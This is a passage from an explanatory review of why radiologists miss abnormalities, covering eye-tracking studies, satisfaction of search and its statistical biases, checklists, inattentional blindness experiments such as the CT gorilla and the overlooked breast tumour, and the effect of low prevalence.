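| Radiologists: dwell time | 228 ms | 175 ms | 0.005 |
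| Radiologists: pupil area | 1,446 pixels | 1,349 pixels | 0.04 |
| Untrained people: dwell time | 197 ms | 180 ms | 0.64 |
| Untrained people: pupil area | 1,426 pixels | 1,714 pixels | 0.23 |

Radiologists looked at missed nodules for about 30% longer than at normal tissue, a difference of only 53 thousandths of a second, and their pupils were about 7% larger. Untrained people showed no significant difference on either measure. DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that training enables radiologists' visual systems to detect nodules that the radiologists do not consciously recognise.

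These misses would count as recognition errors under the one-second rule because the dwell times are so short. DiGirolamo calls the threshold for conscious recognition arbitrary in CDAS's *Eye-tracking to find missed Lung Nodules*, a project summary on a cancer research data site. The dwell times are far below the 3.1 seconds that Manning's readers spent on missed nodules. The two experiments used different kinds of image, and a small nodule may be on the screen only briefly as a CT reader scrolls.

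The radiologists may still have been conscious of some of these nodules. In earlier work, according to Radiology Business, DiGirolamo tried to rule this out by having radiologists click one mouse button on each nodule and the other on each place where they had considered reporting one. This method removes the suspicions that radiologists notice and record, but they could easily have a doubt that lasts a fifth of a second and not click.

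The nodules might also draw longer looks simply because they look different from the tissue around them. The untrained group was included to test this, since a merely eye-catching spot should slow anyone down, but six people are too few for a strong test. Their pupil measurements at nodules and on normal scans differed by 288 pixels, about three times the radiologists' difference, and the result still wasn't significant, so the measurements must vary a great deal from person to person. Finding a significant effect in only one group also doesn't establish that the groups differ. Diagnostic Imaging reports a separate comparison in which medical students also did not look longer at the nodules they missed, which makes the case for training a little stronger.

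Even if the effect is real and depends on training, "detection" may be too strong a word. A nodule that doesn't look suspicious enough to report may still look more suspicious than healthy tissue, and the eye might well linger on it slightly. Weak evidence would then be enough to explain the longer gaze, without a separate non-conscious process that had correctly identified a nodule.

A stronger claim would be that gaze alone can reveal where the missed nodules are. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2023) reported in a conference abstract, *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules*, that a machine-learning program located 78% of the missed nodules from eye and pupil measurements, without the CT images or the radiologists' answers. The abstract gives no false positive rate. A program could reach 78% by flagging most of the places where a radiologist's eyes paused, but it could then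 produce too many false positives to be useful in a clinic.

### Eyesight is not the only limit

Manning's readers looked at every nodule they missed, and those nodules were about as conspicuous as the ones they reported. Poor eyesight would mainly cause radiologists to miss nodules that were too faint to make out or that they never looked at. In misses like Manning's, the difficulty is judging what they have already seen. That difficulty could still be a fixed limit, because even a reader with perfect eyesight will confuse a nodule with a blood vessel if the two look alike on a film.

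An experiment with residents suggests that readers can recover some of these misses. The researchers circled every spot on a chest film where a resident's gaze had stayed for more than a second, then showed the same resident the film again. Performance improved by 16%, a figure that Van De Luecht and Reed also report, and the residents found more nodules without raising more false alarms. A second look without circles made no difference. The circles showed only where the residents had looked longest, so they must have looked for a long time at some of the nodules they failed to report the first time.

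## Does finding one abnormality make a radiologist miss another?

Radiologists sometimes miss one finding on an image where they have correctly reported another. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review of errors in reading mammograms, describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a dense mass there, which turned out to be cancer. A CT scan then showed a second cancer in her left breast. Doctors went back to the mammogram and found an asymmetry on that side that nobody had reported.

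Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for missing an abnormality after finding another. The name goes back to Tuddenham and Smith, who suggested in the 1960s that a reader who has found one abnormality is satisfied with the image and stops looking. Psychologists prefer "subsequent search miss", which doesn't presuppose a cause. Adamo and colleagues cite an estimate that such misses make up as much as a third of some kinds of reading error. In the US Army medical centre's collection, the share was 22%.

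These counts don't show that the first finding caused the miss. The asymmetry in the woman's left breast may have been hard to see, and the same radiologist might have missed it even if her right breast had been healthy. Testing whether one finding causes a radiologist to miss another requires two versions of the same image, one with the extra abnormality and one without.

### The same film with and without a nodule

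In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) compared chest films with and without an added simulated lung nodule. Some of the films already showed a real, or "native", abnormality. The nodule never overlapped it, so the native abnormality looked exactly the same in both versions. The researchers scored only what readers reported about the native abnormality. If readers did worse on the version with the nodule, the nodule was the likely reason.

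The readers did worse on native abnormalities when the film also contained a nodule, and their average area under the ROC curve fell (p = 0.025). When the researchers pooled all the readers' answers into a single curve, the fall just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.080). Still, this was the first laboratory evidence that one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to find another.

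The next experiment tested whether readers stop early. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten observers as they read films. A typical inspection lasted 46 seconds. On average, observers found nodules at 18 seconds and native abnormalities at 25, and they reported false positives at 33. They spent the same total time on films with two abnormalities, one or none, although they should have finished sooner on films with a nodule if finding it made them stop searching. Adding a nodule also didn't delay detection of the native abnormalities that they did find.

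Gaze recordings from 1998 fit the 1991 result. In both experiments, readers kept searching after they found the nodule but still missed other abnormalities. The 20 radiologists Berbaum tested for the 1998 recordings looked at the native abnormalities they missed for about as long with a nodule on the film (7.80 seconds) as without one (7.45 seconds). If they had cut their search short, they would have spent less time on the abnormalities they missed. The experiment used only ten films.

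### Do readers stop too soon after all?

The original explanation has recently regained support. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, argue that total inspection time is the wrong measure. A reader who finds a nodule spends some time examining and reporting it, so if the whole inspection takes no longer than usual, less time is left for the rest of the film.

They point to a 2013 CT experiment, again by Berbaum's group, in which this seems to have happened. When a scan contained an added nodule, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that showed it and 12 seconds less on the others, so the total hardly changed. Most readers were residents or fellows, and experienced radiologists may divide their time differently.

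Hollingworth and colleagues then built a task that let them separate searching from reporting. Sixty people without medical training looked for half-transparent faces hidden in photographs of forests. Each photograph had an easy face, a hard face, both or neither, and participants had an average of 30 seconds for each. Participants found 58% of the hard faces that were alone in a photograph, but only 48% of the same faces when an easy face was also present. They searched for 16.5 seconds before moving on when they missed a hard face that was alone, but for only 12.8 seconds, excluding the time taken to report the easy face, when they found the easy face and missed the hard one.

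People who stopped sooner after a first find tended to show a larger effect, but the correlation was modest (r = −0.32). Differences in stopping time account for only about a tenth of the variation in the effect between people.

Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the experiment at a conference and showed the same pattern. They found 69% of the hard faces that were alone and 50% of those that shared a photograph with an easy face. The group was well below the 40 people the researchers had calculated they needed, and radiologists don't train to find faces in a forest.

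Stopping sooner was also partly a sensible choice in this task. Participants knew that no photograph had more than two faces, so after finding one, they had at most one left to find. In the main experiment, a third of the photographs with an easy face also had a hard one, compared with half of those without an easy face. Radiologists have no such limit on the number of abnormalities they might find. The result makes early stopping a credible cause of misses when people are short of time, but it doesn't overturn the evidence from gaze recordings, which came from real chest films.

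### Two other explanations

Berbaum's group proposed two further explanations in the early 1990s. According to the first, called perceptual set, finding one abnormality prepares the radiologist to see more of the same kind. A radiologist who has just found a nodule may keep looking for round spots and overlook a broken rib.

The best evidence that finding one object biases people towards similar ones comes from a simulated airport security task that Adamo and colleagues describe. People searched images of luggage for nearly 100 kinds of forbidden item. They were more likely to miss a second item if it differed from the first in colour or category, and least likely to miss it if the two were identical. But they still missed some identical second items, which this bias can't explain.

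Similarity between lesions may also matter less to experienced readers. Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, tested 34 people with experience in breast imaging and 42 students on computer-generated mammograms. Each image had up to two lesions, either masses or calcifications (small calcium deposits). After finding one lesion, students found 37% of second lesions of the same type but only 19% of those of the other type. Experienced readers found about 29% of the same type and 30% of the other type, so similarity made no difference to their accuracy, though they found similar second lesions faster.

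Experience didn't reduce the overall effect in this study. Both groups found an average of 30% of second lesions, compared with 52% of matching lesions that appeared alone. The experienced readers were also no better than the students at finding single lesions, and both groups marked healthy spots in more than half of the images. The task probably made little use of radiologists' knowledge, so it is weak evidence about how much experience reduces the effect in a clinic.

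The other explanation from the 1990s, resource depletion, is that a first finding takes up attention and working memory (the small store for things held briefly in mind), leaving less of both for the rest of the search. In one experiment described by Adamo and colleagues, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the screen as soon as they found it. In another, clutter around a target made no difference when the target was alone, but made people miss it more often when they had already found something else.

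Some of these misses resemble the attentional blink, a lapse in which people fail to identify a second target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after a first. The blink can hardly be the main cause on chest films, because it lasts only about half a second. Berbaum's observers found native abnormalities an average of about seven seconds after nodules, and his readers looked at the ones they missed for more than seven seconds.

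If a full working memory causes the misses, filling it with something else should cause more. Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search*, tested this in three experiments by giving people a memory task during the search. The extra task didn't change how often they found the second target. Adamo and colleagues add that nobody has explicitly tested resource depletion in radiology, and that the theory doesn't explain why a target should keep using up attention after someone has found it.

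Adamo and colleagues propose their own theory to fill this gap. They suggest that after someone finds a target, it stays in working memory as a template, a mental picture of what to look for. The template takes up room there and draws attention to similar objects, and both effects fade with time. This would explain why people who search for longer miss less. The theory fits most of the laboratory results, but Adamo and colleagues describe it as largely untested. The mammogram experiment supports it only in part, because participants found similar lesions clearly faster but only students found more of them.

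### Why the usual comparison exaggerates the effect

Many of the psychologists' experiments have a flaw that exaggerates the effect. They compare how often people find a hard target when it is alone with how often they find it after finding an easy one. The second rate excludes every display in which people found the hard target first. In most of those displays, the "hard" target happened to be easy to spot, so excluding them lowers the rate.

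Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, show the problem with an example. Suppose people find the hard target 65% of the time and the easy one 90% of the time, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. When they find both, they find the easy one first in 80% of cases. In 1,000 displays with both targets, the results would be:

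| Outcome | Displays |
|---|---|
| Found both, easy target first | 468 |
| Found both, hard target first | 117 |
| Found only the easy target | 315 |
| Found only the hard target | 65 |
| Found neither | 35 |

The usual method counts only the displays in which people found the easy target and then the hard one (468) or found only the easy one (315). People therefore found the hard target in 468 of 783 displays, or 60%. That is five percentage points below the 65% for a hard target on its own, even though the easy target had no effect in this example. A researcher might wrongly conclude that it had interfered.

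Hollingworth's team and the mammogram researchers reduced the bias by using matched images. For each display with two targets, they made two copies, each with a different target removed. They then compared how often people found a target second with how often they found the same target in the same place on its own. This removes differences due to the layout, but it can't correct for lapses in attention, which can also make a target hard to find on a particular trial. The large drop in the mammogram study may therefore still be somewhat inflated.

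Becker and colleagues leave the biased figure as it is and calculate what it should be if there were no effect:

expected rate = (h × r) / (h × r + 1 − h)

Here h is the hit rate for the hard target, and r is the share of double finds in which the easy target was found first. With the numbers above, h × r = 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, so the expected rate is 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.35), or about 60%. If people found the hard target in 50% of the counted displays, the real effect would be 10 percentage points, but the usual comparison with 65% would give 15.

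When Becker and colleagues applied the correction to two of their own experiments, with 59 students in all, effects that had been statistically significant disappeared. In a data set published by Adamo's group, the effect remained but shrank from 1.63 standard deviations by the usual method to 1.50 with matched images and 0.95 with the formula. The effect in the forest experiment also remains after the correction. People without medical training found 46%, compared with the 55% expected from the formula, and the radiologists found 47%, compared with an expected 66%.

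Even in a fair comparison, how much finding one target seems to hurt the search for another depends partly on how often people find a target that appears alone. In an experiment reported in *Great expectations*, two groups found both targets about equally often, in 56% and 53% of the displays that had two. The measured effect still differed significantly between the groups because of how many single targets each found.

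The chest-film experiments avoid the selection problem because Berbaum's group counted a native abnormality as found whether the reader reported it before or after the nodule. Because this scoring ignores order, the results show that readers do worse when a nodule is present, but not that the effect depends on finding the nodule first.

### Missing an abnormality or declining to report it

Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues repeated the experiment with digital chest images in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (2015) and got a different result. Twenty radiologists read 64 images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the images showed another abnormality. The nodule had no measurable effect on how accurately the radiologists detected these other abnormalities (P = .93), but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report them (P < .001).

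In a later experiment with the same design, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2017, *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*) tested 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day. When the researchers added a nodule, the hit rate for other abnormalities fell from 0.39 to 0.33 and the false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.05. These rates are midpoints of a range for each condition, so they give only rough estimates of d′ and the criterion c. The d′ is about 1.0 without the nodule and 1.2 with it, and c rises from 0.78 to 1.04. By these estimates, the nodule made the radiologists more reluctant to report abnormalities but no worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones.

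This kind of change both helps and harms patients. Suppose radiologists with these rates read 1,000 films, 100 of which show an abnormality. Without added nodules, they would report 39 of the 100 and raise 90 false alarms. With a nodule on every film, they would report 33 and raise 45 false alarms. Six more patients would have an unreported abnormality, while 45 would avoid a false alarm. A fall in accuracy, as in 1990, would not bring this benefit.

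In some diseases, finding one abnormality makes a second more likely, so a stricter threshold for the second is hard to justify. According to *Why we still miss breast cancers*, between 6% and 60% of breast malignancies may consist of more than one tumour, so a radiologist who has found one has good reason to take a doubtful shadow elsewhere more seriously.

Radiologists may now see the second abnormality and decide against reporting it, but a less thorough search could also explain the results. Someone who searches less thoroughly would report fewer abnormalities and raise fewer false alarms, because they would overlook both tumours and harmless shadows in the areas they skip. In the 2015 experiment, the nodule didn't change inspection time (P = .58), which Berbaum and colleagues took as evidence that the readers had not searched less. Hollingworth's objection applies here too, since the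 readers may have spent some of that time on the nodule. In the 1991 experiment, false positives came later than correct reports, so ending the search slightly early would lose more false positives than correct reports. False positives also fell more than hits in the fatigue experiment, by half compared with 15%. The explanation that radiologists search less is speculative, but finding a change in threshold isn't enough to rule it out.

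It is also unclear how much the effect has changed since 1990. Berbaum and colleagues reanalysed their early experiments with newer methods and found that readers had become not only less accurate (P < .01) but also more reluctant (P < .01), as in later studies. The reluctance may therefore have been there all along, while the loss of accuracy disappeared. Adamo and colleagues, however, describe the early film results as mainly a fall in hits with no change in false alarms. Berbaum and colleagues say they don't know why the effect changed, but suggest that radiologists' education and practice may have played a part. The move from film to digital images is another possible reason.

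Tiredness doesn't seem to be the cause. *Does fatigue have any impact on satisfaction of search?* (2017) reports that tired readers showed the same shift as rested ones, but the comparison was indirect because the rested readers came from an earlier study. Krupinski, Schartz and colleagues found the same shift in a second study, of fractures, although tired readers there spent less time on each case.

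### Checklists and other remedies

Tuddenham's remedy, in 1962, was to search in a fixed order, and he proposed training radiologists with a device that would guide them across the film automatically. A checklist is a simpler way to do much the same thing, and Berbaum's group tested one in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* Twenty radiologists read 57 chest films with and without an added nodule while working through a written list, which began with an overall impression of the film and went on to the lungs.

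With the checklist, the nodule no longer reduced accuracy, but accuracy was poor throughout. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the earlier group who had read the same films while talking aloud. The checklist seems to have removed the difference between the two kinds of film by lowering overall accuracy. The comparison is imperfect, since neither group read the films in the ordinary way, but the researchers concluded that they couldn't recommend checklists for this purpose.

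According to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, a trade-press report on the study, 18 of the 20 readers also found the checklist tedious and time-consuming. The half who said they would consider using one were less accurate than the others (0.64 compared with 0.71) and showed a larger satisfaction-of-search effect. The researchers suspected the list had disrupted the readers' own way of searching.

Readers also had to look away from the film to consult the list, which could have caused the poor results. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues therefore tested a spoken version with 20 radiologists and 64 digital images in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016). Adding a nodule still made the readers much more reluctant to report other abnormalities (P < 0.001). The researchers thought a spoken checklist might help students organise their search, but did not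 think it prevents these misses. Adamo and colleagues almost certainly left out a "not" when they wrote in their review that checklists "did affect" the error rates, given the results of the two experiments.

Better images don't necessarily help. In a 1994 experiment that Adamo and colleagues describe, radiologists made more of these errors on images with an injected contrast dye than on plain films. The researchers suspected that the dye had drawn attention away from the darker areas. Software that marks suspicious spots made no difference in a 2007 experiment.

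*Why we still miss breast cancers* advises radiologists to survey the whole mammogram systematically before they concentrate on the main finding. The checklist experiments give little reason to expect much from a fixed routine, but unlike the checklists, this advice would have radiologists look at the rest of the image before they become absorbed in the obvious tumour.

The most promising laboratory result is that people find a second target more often once the first is gone. In one experiment, each search ended when the participant found a target, and the same display came back a few trials later without it. Participants then found the remaining target as often as targets that had been alone from the start. A reading program could do the same by hiding each abnormality once the radiologist has marked it, and Adamo and colleagues call for research on the idea. Hiding the abnormality might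 help if the sight of it holds the radiologist's attention, but it may not if knowing they have already found something makes radiologists stricter about what they call abnormal, since they would still remember finding it.

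## Why do radiologists overlook large objects they are not searching for?

Radiologists can overlook an object because they are looking for something else, even when the object is much larger than their target. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attention is on another task. In the satisfaction of search experiments, by contrast, readers were looking for any abnormality on the film, including the ones they missed.

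In the best-known example, a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video of a ball game and count the passes made by the players in white. About half of the viewers did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the middle of the game.

### A gorilla in the lung

Those viewers had no particular skill at counting passes. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, tested whether experts would do better at a task they knew well. They asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in five chest CTs. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, with 48 times the volume of the average nodule, into the last scan. According to Hughes (2013), in *When Experts Go Blind*, the gorilla appeared on five consecutive images in a stack of 239. It was half transparent on the first, fully visible on the third, and then faded out.

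Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report the gorilla. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked at its location. These 12 probably never recognised it, since a radiologist who recognised a gorilla would be unlikely to dismiss it as normal lung tissue.

Another 25 people without medical training did the same task, and none of them saw the gorilla. They also found only 12% of the nodules, compared with 55% for the radiologists.

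People who were looking for the gorilla could usually, but not always, see it. To check whether it was simply hard to see, Drew and colleagues asked observers to judge whether it was present, and the observers were right 88% of the time.

Satisfaction of search is an unlikely explanation. A scan could contain several nodules, so the radiologists had to keep searching after marking each one. More than half of those who missed the gorilla looked at its location. Satisfaction of search also concerns abnormalities that the reader is trying to find, and the radiologists were not looking for a gorilla.

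### A breast tumour on a lung scan

Radiologists have no reason to expect a gorilla, but their training might still protect them against missing a real disease. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues tested this in *The invisible breast cancer* (2021) with 50 radiologists, about half still in training. The task was to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 millimetres on a practice scan and six others. The last scan, from a real patient, also showed enlarged lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 centimetres across, which was visible on 17 of the 66 slices.

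After this scan, the radiologists answered four yes-or-no questions. The first two were whether the scan had seemed different from the others and whether they had noticed any other medically relevant findings. The other two were specifically about breast cancer and enlarged lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the 50 (66%) reported no sign of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) reported no enlarged nodes.

The true miss rates may be slightly higher, because a direct question about breast cancer can prompt someone to say yes. Two of the 17 radiologists who said they had seen signs of breast cancer had just answered that they noticed no other medically relevant findings. If those two were guessing, 70% missed the tumour.

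In a second study, 30 other radiologists viewed the same scan and a normal one online. For each scan, they reported what they saw by ticking options on a list: lung nodules, a breast mass, enlarged lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, or no major findings. Only one radiologist (3%) missed the breast tumour, and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. Nobody ticked either for the normal scan. The tumour was therefore easy to see for a radiologist who had a reason to check the breast. The evidence that the list helped with the lymph nodes is weaker (p = 0.053).

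The list named the breast mass, so it told readers where to look and what to look for. The result therefore does not show that radiologists would have found the tumour if told to look for anything abnormal. The list may also have encouraged readers to report more in general, since 14 of the 30 ticked pneumonia, which was not among the abnormalities that Williams and colleagues chose the scan for. A third group with a general instruction and no list would have shown how much of the improvement came from a broader search and how much from the hint. The second group also read only two scans, whereas the first had marked nodules on a series of scans before reaching the one with the tumour.

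The radiologists in the first study missed the tumour about twice as often as the lymph nodes, even though it was so large. Williams and colleagues suggest that its location was the reason. The lymph nodes were inside the chest wall, where the radiologists were searching for nodules, while the tumour was outside it, in the breast. Ignoring the breast is a sensible way to find lung nodules quickly. Those who missed the tumour looked at it for only half a second on average, so some may hardly have looked at the breast at all. At least some of these misses may therefore have been search errors, unlike most of the misses in the gorilla experiment.

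### Does experience help?

Williams and colleagues compared the radiologists who noticed the tumour with those who missed it, and calculated a Bayes factor for each comparison. In this study, the Bayes factor is how many times more likely the results are if the groups do not differ than if they do. The researchers treated a value above 3 as moderate evidence of no difference, a value below a third as moderate evidence of a difference, and anything in between as too weak for a strong conclusion.

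| | Noticed the tumour | Missed it | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 12.8 | 12.1 | 3.35 |
| Lung nodules found | 60% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Share of the image searched | 49% | 44% | 2.04 |
| Time spent on the scan | 145 s | 122 s | 1.47 |
| Chest CTs read per week | 55 | 33 | 1.45 |
| Time spent looking at the tumour | 2.3 s | 0.5 s | 0.48 |

Only the first two values exceed 3, and only slightly. Someone who initially thought a difference in experience was as likely as not should put the chance of no difference at 77% after seeing a Bayes factor of 3.35. The confidence interval is also wide. On average, radiologists who notice such a tumour could have anywhere from seven fewer to eight more years of experience than those who miss it.

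The study provides even less evidence about whether reading more chest CTs helps radiologists notice these findings. Those who noticed the tumour read more scans per week, and so did those who noticed the lymph nodes (47 compared with 24), but both differences could be due to chance. The claim in the paper's subtitle that experience "does not protect" against these misses is therefore stronger than its evidence. The study does show that some trained radiologists miss a large tumour.

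In the gorilla experiment, four of the 24 radiologists saw the gorilla and none of the 25 untrained people did. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review co-written by Simons, argues that this is weak evidence that training helps, because so few people noticed the gorilla. If training made no difference and four of the 49 people noticed, there would be about a 5% chance that all four were radiologists. If only three had noticed, the chance that all three were radiologists would be 11%. Even a real difference might not come from better perception. The untrained people were learning a new and difficult task, which may have left them less attention for anything else.

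Studies with larger samples have not settled whether experience helps people notice unexpected objects. In a survey that Hults and colleagues describe, 699 anaesthesiologists and residents saw a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart, and only 34 (4.9%) reported it. The head was reported by 5.4% of those with up to five years of experience and 2.7% of those with 16 or more, but so few people noticed it that this difference is weak evidence of an effect of experience. In a study of chiropractic students, however, nine of 26 fourth-year students noticed the more visible gorillas, compared with one of 25 second-year students. That study was small, and all the students watched the same projected images.

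Hughes defends the radiologists who missed the gorilla. She argues that their narrow focus makes them good at finding cancer, and that a broader focus might have caused them to miss dangerous nodules. The breast tumour study offers some evidence against this trade-off, because the radiologists who noticed the tumour found as many nodules as the others. They took about 24 seconds longer over the scan on average, so noticing more may take more time, but this difference could also be due to chance.

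### Which of these misses count as inattentional blindness?

Hults and colleagues set three conditions for a test of inattentional blindness. The object must be entirely unexpected, people must be able to do their main task without detecting it, and the researchers must measure directly whether people noticed it. The first condition usually limits an experiment to one object and one trial, because anyone who has spotted an unexpected object, such as a gorilla, will watch for others and divide their attention between two tasks.

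By these standards, the gorilla experiment with radiologists is the strongest of the five radiology papers they reviewed. Their only complaint is that Drew and colleagues asked three increasingly specific questions about the gorilla without saying which answers counted as noticing it. The survey of anaesthesiologists falls short because it asked people to point out remarkable findings, which made any abnormality part of the task. The study of chiropractic students showed them three gorillas, so only the first could have been unexpected.

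Hults and colleagues have two objections to the breast tumour study. The scan contained two unexpected abnormalities, and the results do not show which one each radiologist noticed first. Noticing the lymph nodes may have led some of them to look for other abnormalities, including in the breast. Second, radiologists know a chest CT can show disease outside the lungs and may have kept some attention free for it.

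Williams and colleagues maintain that their results count as inattentional blindness. The tumour was plainly visible, most readers missed it, and readers found it easily when it was mentioned in a list. The disagreement is mostly about the word "unexpected". Radiologists surely know that breast tumours exist, but they may not expect one while they are marking lung nodules. Experimenters have to use something absurd, like a gorilla, to be certain that an object is unexpected, but using such an object reveals less about the mistakes that harm patients.

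The distinction affects which remedies might work. A meta-analysis of 74 samples, which Hults and colleagues cite, found little evidence that tests of attention and working memory predict who will notice an unexpected object, although such tests do predict how well people divide their attention between tasks. If these misses are true inattentional blindness, hospitals can't prevent them by hiring people with better attention. Training radiologists to expect the object might still help, and so might having a second person examine the scan for a different purpose.

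### Misses in ordinary clinical work

A radiologist reading a patient's chest CT looks for more than nodules, and the request may mention a breast lump. Williams and colleagues also showed the scan only in the display setting that brings out the lungs, whereas a clinical reader can switch to others. The 66% therefore does not measure how often radiologists overlook large breast tumours in practice, and the true figure is probably much lower.

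Still, radiologists do overlook large, unexpected objects in real patients. Doctors sometimes use a guidewire to thread a tube into a blood vessel, and must then remove the wire. In one case that Hults and colleagues mention, radiologists, emergency physicians and intensive care doctors all missed a guidewire left in a patient, although it was visible on chest X-rays and CT scans. In another, a 15-centimetre piece of an epidural catheter stayed in a patient for 12 years, despite several scans that could have revealed it.

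Case reports cannot establish why anyone missed these objects. Some of the doctors may have seen the guidewire and assumed it belonged to a tube the patient still needed, which would be an interpretive error. Other omissions may be deliberate. In one study, only about a quarter of the reports mentioned an extra rib visible on a CT scan, but many radiologists may have seen the rib and thought it not worth reporting.

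Hults and colleagues also describe a study that provides better evidence, using brain MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 of the patients (35%). Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients, so they missed them in about 8%. The list in the breast tumour study had a similar effect, but here the comparison was with ordinary clinical readings. Part of the difference may still be due to the two radiologists having a lower threshold for reporting a lesion.

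Radiologists can miss something obvious even during a general review of an image. In an experiment Hughes describes, about 60% of radiologists reviewing chest X-rays did not notice that one was missing a collarbone. Unlike a gorilla or a tumour, a missing bone is not an object that can catch the eye. To notice it, a radiologist has to check that the bone is there, which few would think to do while looking for signs of disease.

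In one experiment, the search instruction had no significant effect on which abnormalities readers found. Williams and her colleagues told some readers that the patients on a set of abdominal CTs were liver donors and told others that they were kidney donors. Readers searched the organ for donation more thoroughly but did not find significantly more abnormalities in it than in the other organ. On average, they found only 44% of all abnormalities. Each reader saw four abnormal scans, two with a liver problem and two with a kidney problem, so they may soon have learned to check both organs. The liver and kidneys are also close together, and radiologists expect disease in both. An instruction may do more harm when it leads readers to ignore a region altogether.

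The doctors who receive a radiologist's report can overlook things in it too. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and asked them to describe the abnormalities. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. When it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, 75% of the physicians marked it or commented on it. When it described a normal eye examination, only 22% did. Some of the others may have noticed the sentence about the eyes but thought it too trivial to mention, so probably fewer than 78% missed it.

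### Searching for "anything else"

Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, argue that the gorilla is a poor model of a missed incidental finding. Radiologists know that they should report a broken rib or a tumour even if the request asks only about pneumonia, but they have not been asked to look for gorillas. Satisfaction of search is also a poor model, because it requires a first finding, and an incidental finding may be the only abnormality on the scan.

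They therefore designed a laboratory task called mixed hybrid search. Participants memorise three pictures, such as a particular rabbit, and three categories, such as furniture or masks. They then search displays of 4 to 16 photographed objects for anything that matches. The pictures stand for the disease that the clinician asked about, and the categories stand for the less well-defined findings that a radiologist should also report. In one experiment, 12 people did the task with different mixtures of targets:

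| Share of targets that came from a category | Missed pictures | Missed category targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 9% | 23% |
| 80% | 17% | 14% |

Participants missed more than a third of category targets when these were the less common kind, as incidental findings usually are. This happened even though they knew the categories and the objects were easy to recognise. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people learn how long to search partly from how long it takes to find the easier targets, and so give up before checking properly for the harder ones.

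Part of the effect comes from rarity, since the gap disappeared when category targets were common. Rubtsova and Gorbunova (2022), in *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms*, got a similar result with 14 people searching for groceries, and they consider rarity the main cause. But category targets were also rarer in their mixed task, so it cannot separate the effect of rarity from the effect of having only a broad idea of the target. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed more than twice as many category targets as pictures even when the two were equally common, so having only a broad idea of the target also seems to cause misses.

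Finding a picture did not make participants more likely to miss a category target in the same display. In a version of the experiment where both could appear together, participants found both 61.6% of the time, almost exactly the 61.4% expected if finding one had no effect on finding the other. When two category targets appeared together, they found both 57% of the time, compared with an expected 42%. Finding the first may have reminded them to look for another, which suggested that reminders might reduce these misses.

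Follow-up experiments with the same task tested whether participants missed category targets because they had forgotten the categories. As a reminder, after about every ten displays, participants saw one with a red box around a single object and had to say whether that object was a target. They recognised 98% of the boxed category targets, so they had not forgotten the categories. But the reminders did not work, and participants still missed about 30% of category targets when they had to search for them. Even with only one picture and one category to remember, they missed 26%.

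Asking a separate question about the categories did not help either. Participants first answered whether any of the pictures was present, then whether anything from the categories was. They missed 35% of the category targets. They took just over two seconds to answer the first question but only about one second to answer the next, so they apparently did not search the display again with much care.

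The only remedy that worked was a checklist on which participants had to answer yes or no for each of the six targets. With it, they missed 18% of category targets, about half the rate in Wolfe's earlier version without a checklist. But each display took about 8.5 seconds and at least seven mouse clicks. Radiologists could hardly do this for every disease that might appear on a CT scan, and the checklists that Berbaum's group tested on chest films did not improve accuracy.

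More thorough searching also turns up more harmless findings. Wolfe and colleagues cite a review that found incidental findings in 24% of examinations, and a study of 5,800 people in which about 10% of brain scans showed a possible one. Doctors followed up about 3% of the scans, and most of those findings had no direct consequences for the patient. If 10 in 1,000 patients have a serious incidental finding and a checklist cuts the miss rate from 36% to 18%, it would catch about two more of those findings per 1,000 patients. If it also raised the false positive rate by five percentage points, it would cause about 50 more false alarms.

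A shorter checklist could limit both drawbacks. A radiologist reading a chest CT might have to check for only a few serious findings outside the lungs, such as a breast mass. In the second study by Williams and colleagues, 29 of 30 readers reported the tumour when they used a list of this kind. But they used the list only twice. Readers who had to tick the same boxes all day for findings that almost never appear might start ticking them without looking.

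## Do radiologists miss more when disease is rare?

In Wolfe's hybrid search task, people missed more of the category targets when they were the less common kind. Rarity has the same effect when people look for only one kind of target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and two colleagues varied how often the target appeared. Untrained people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

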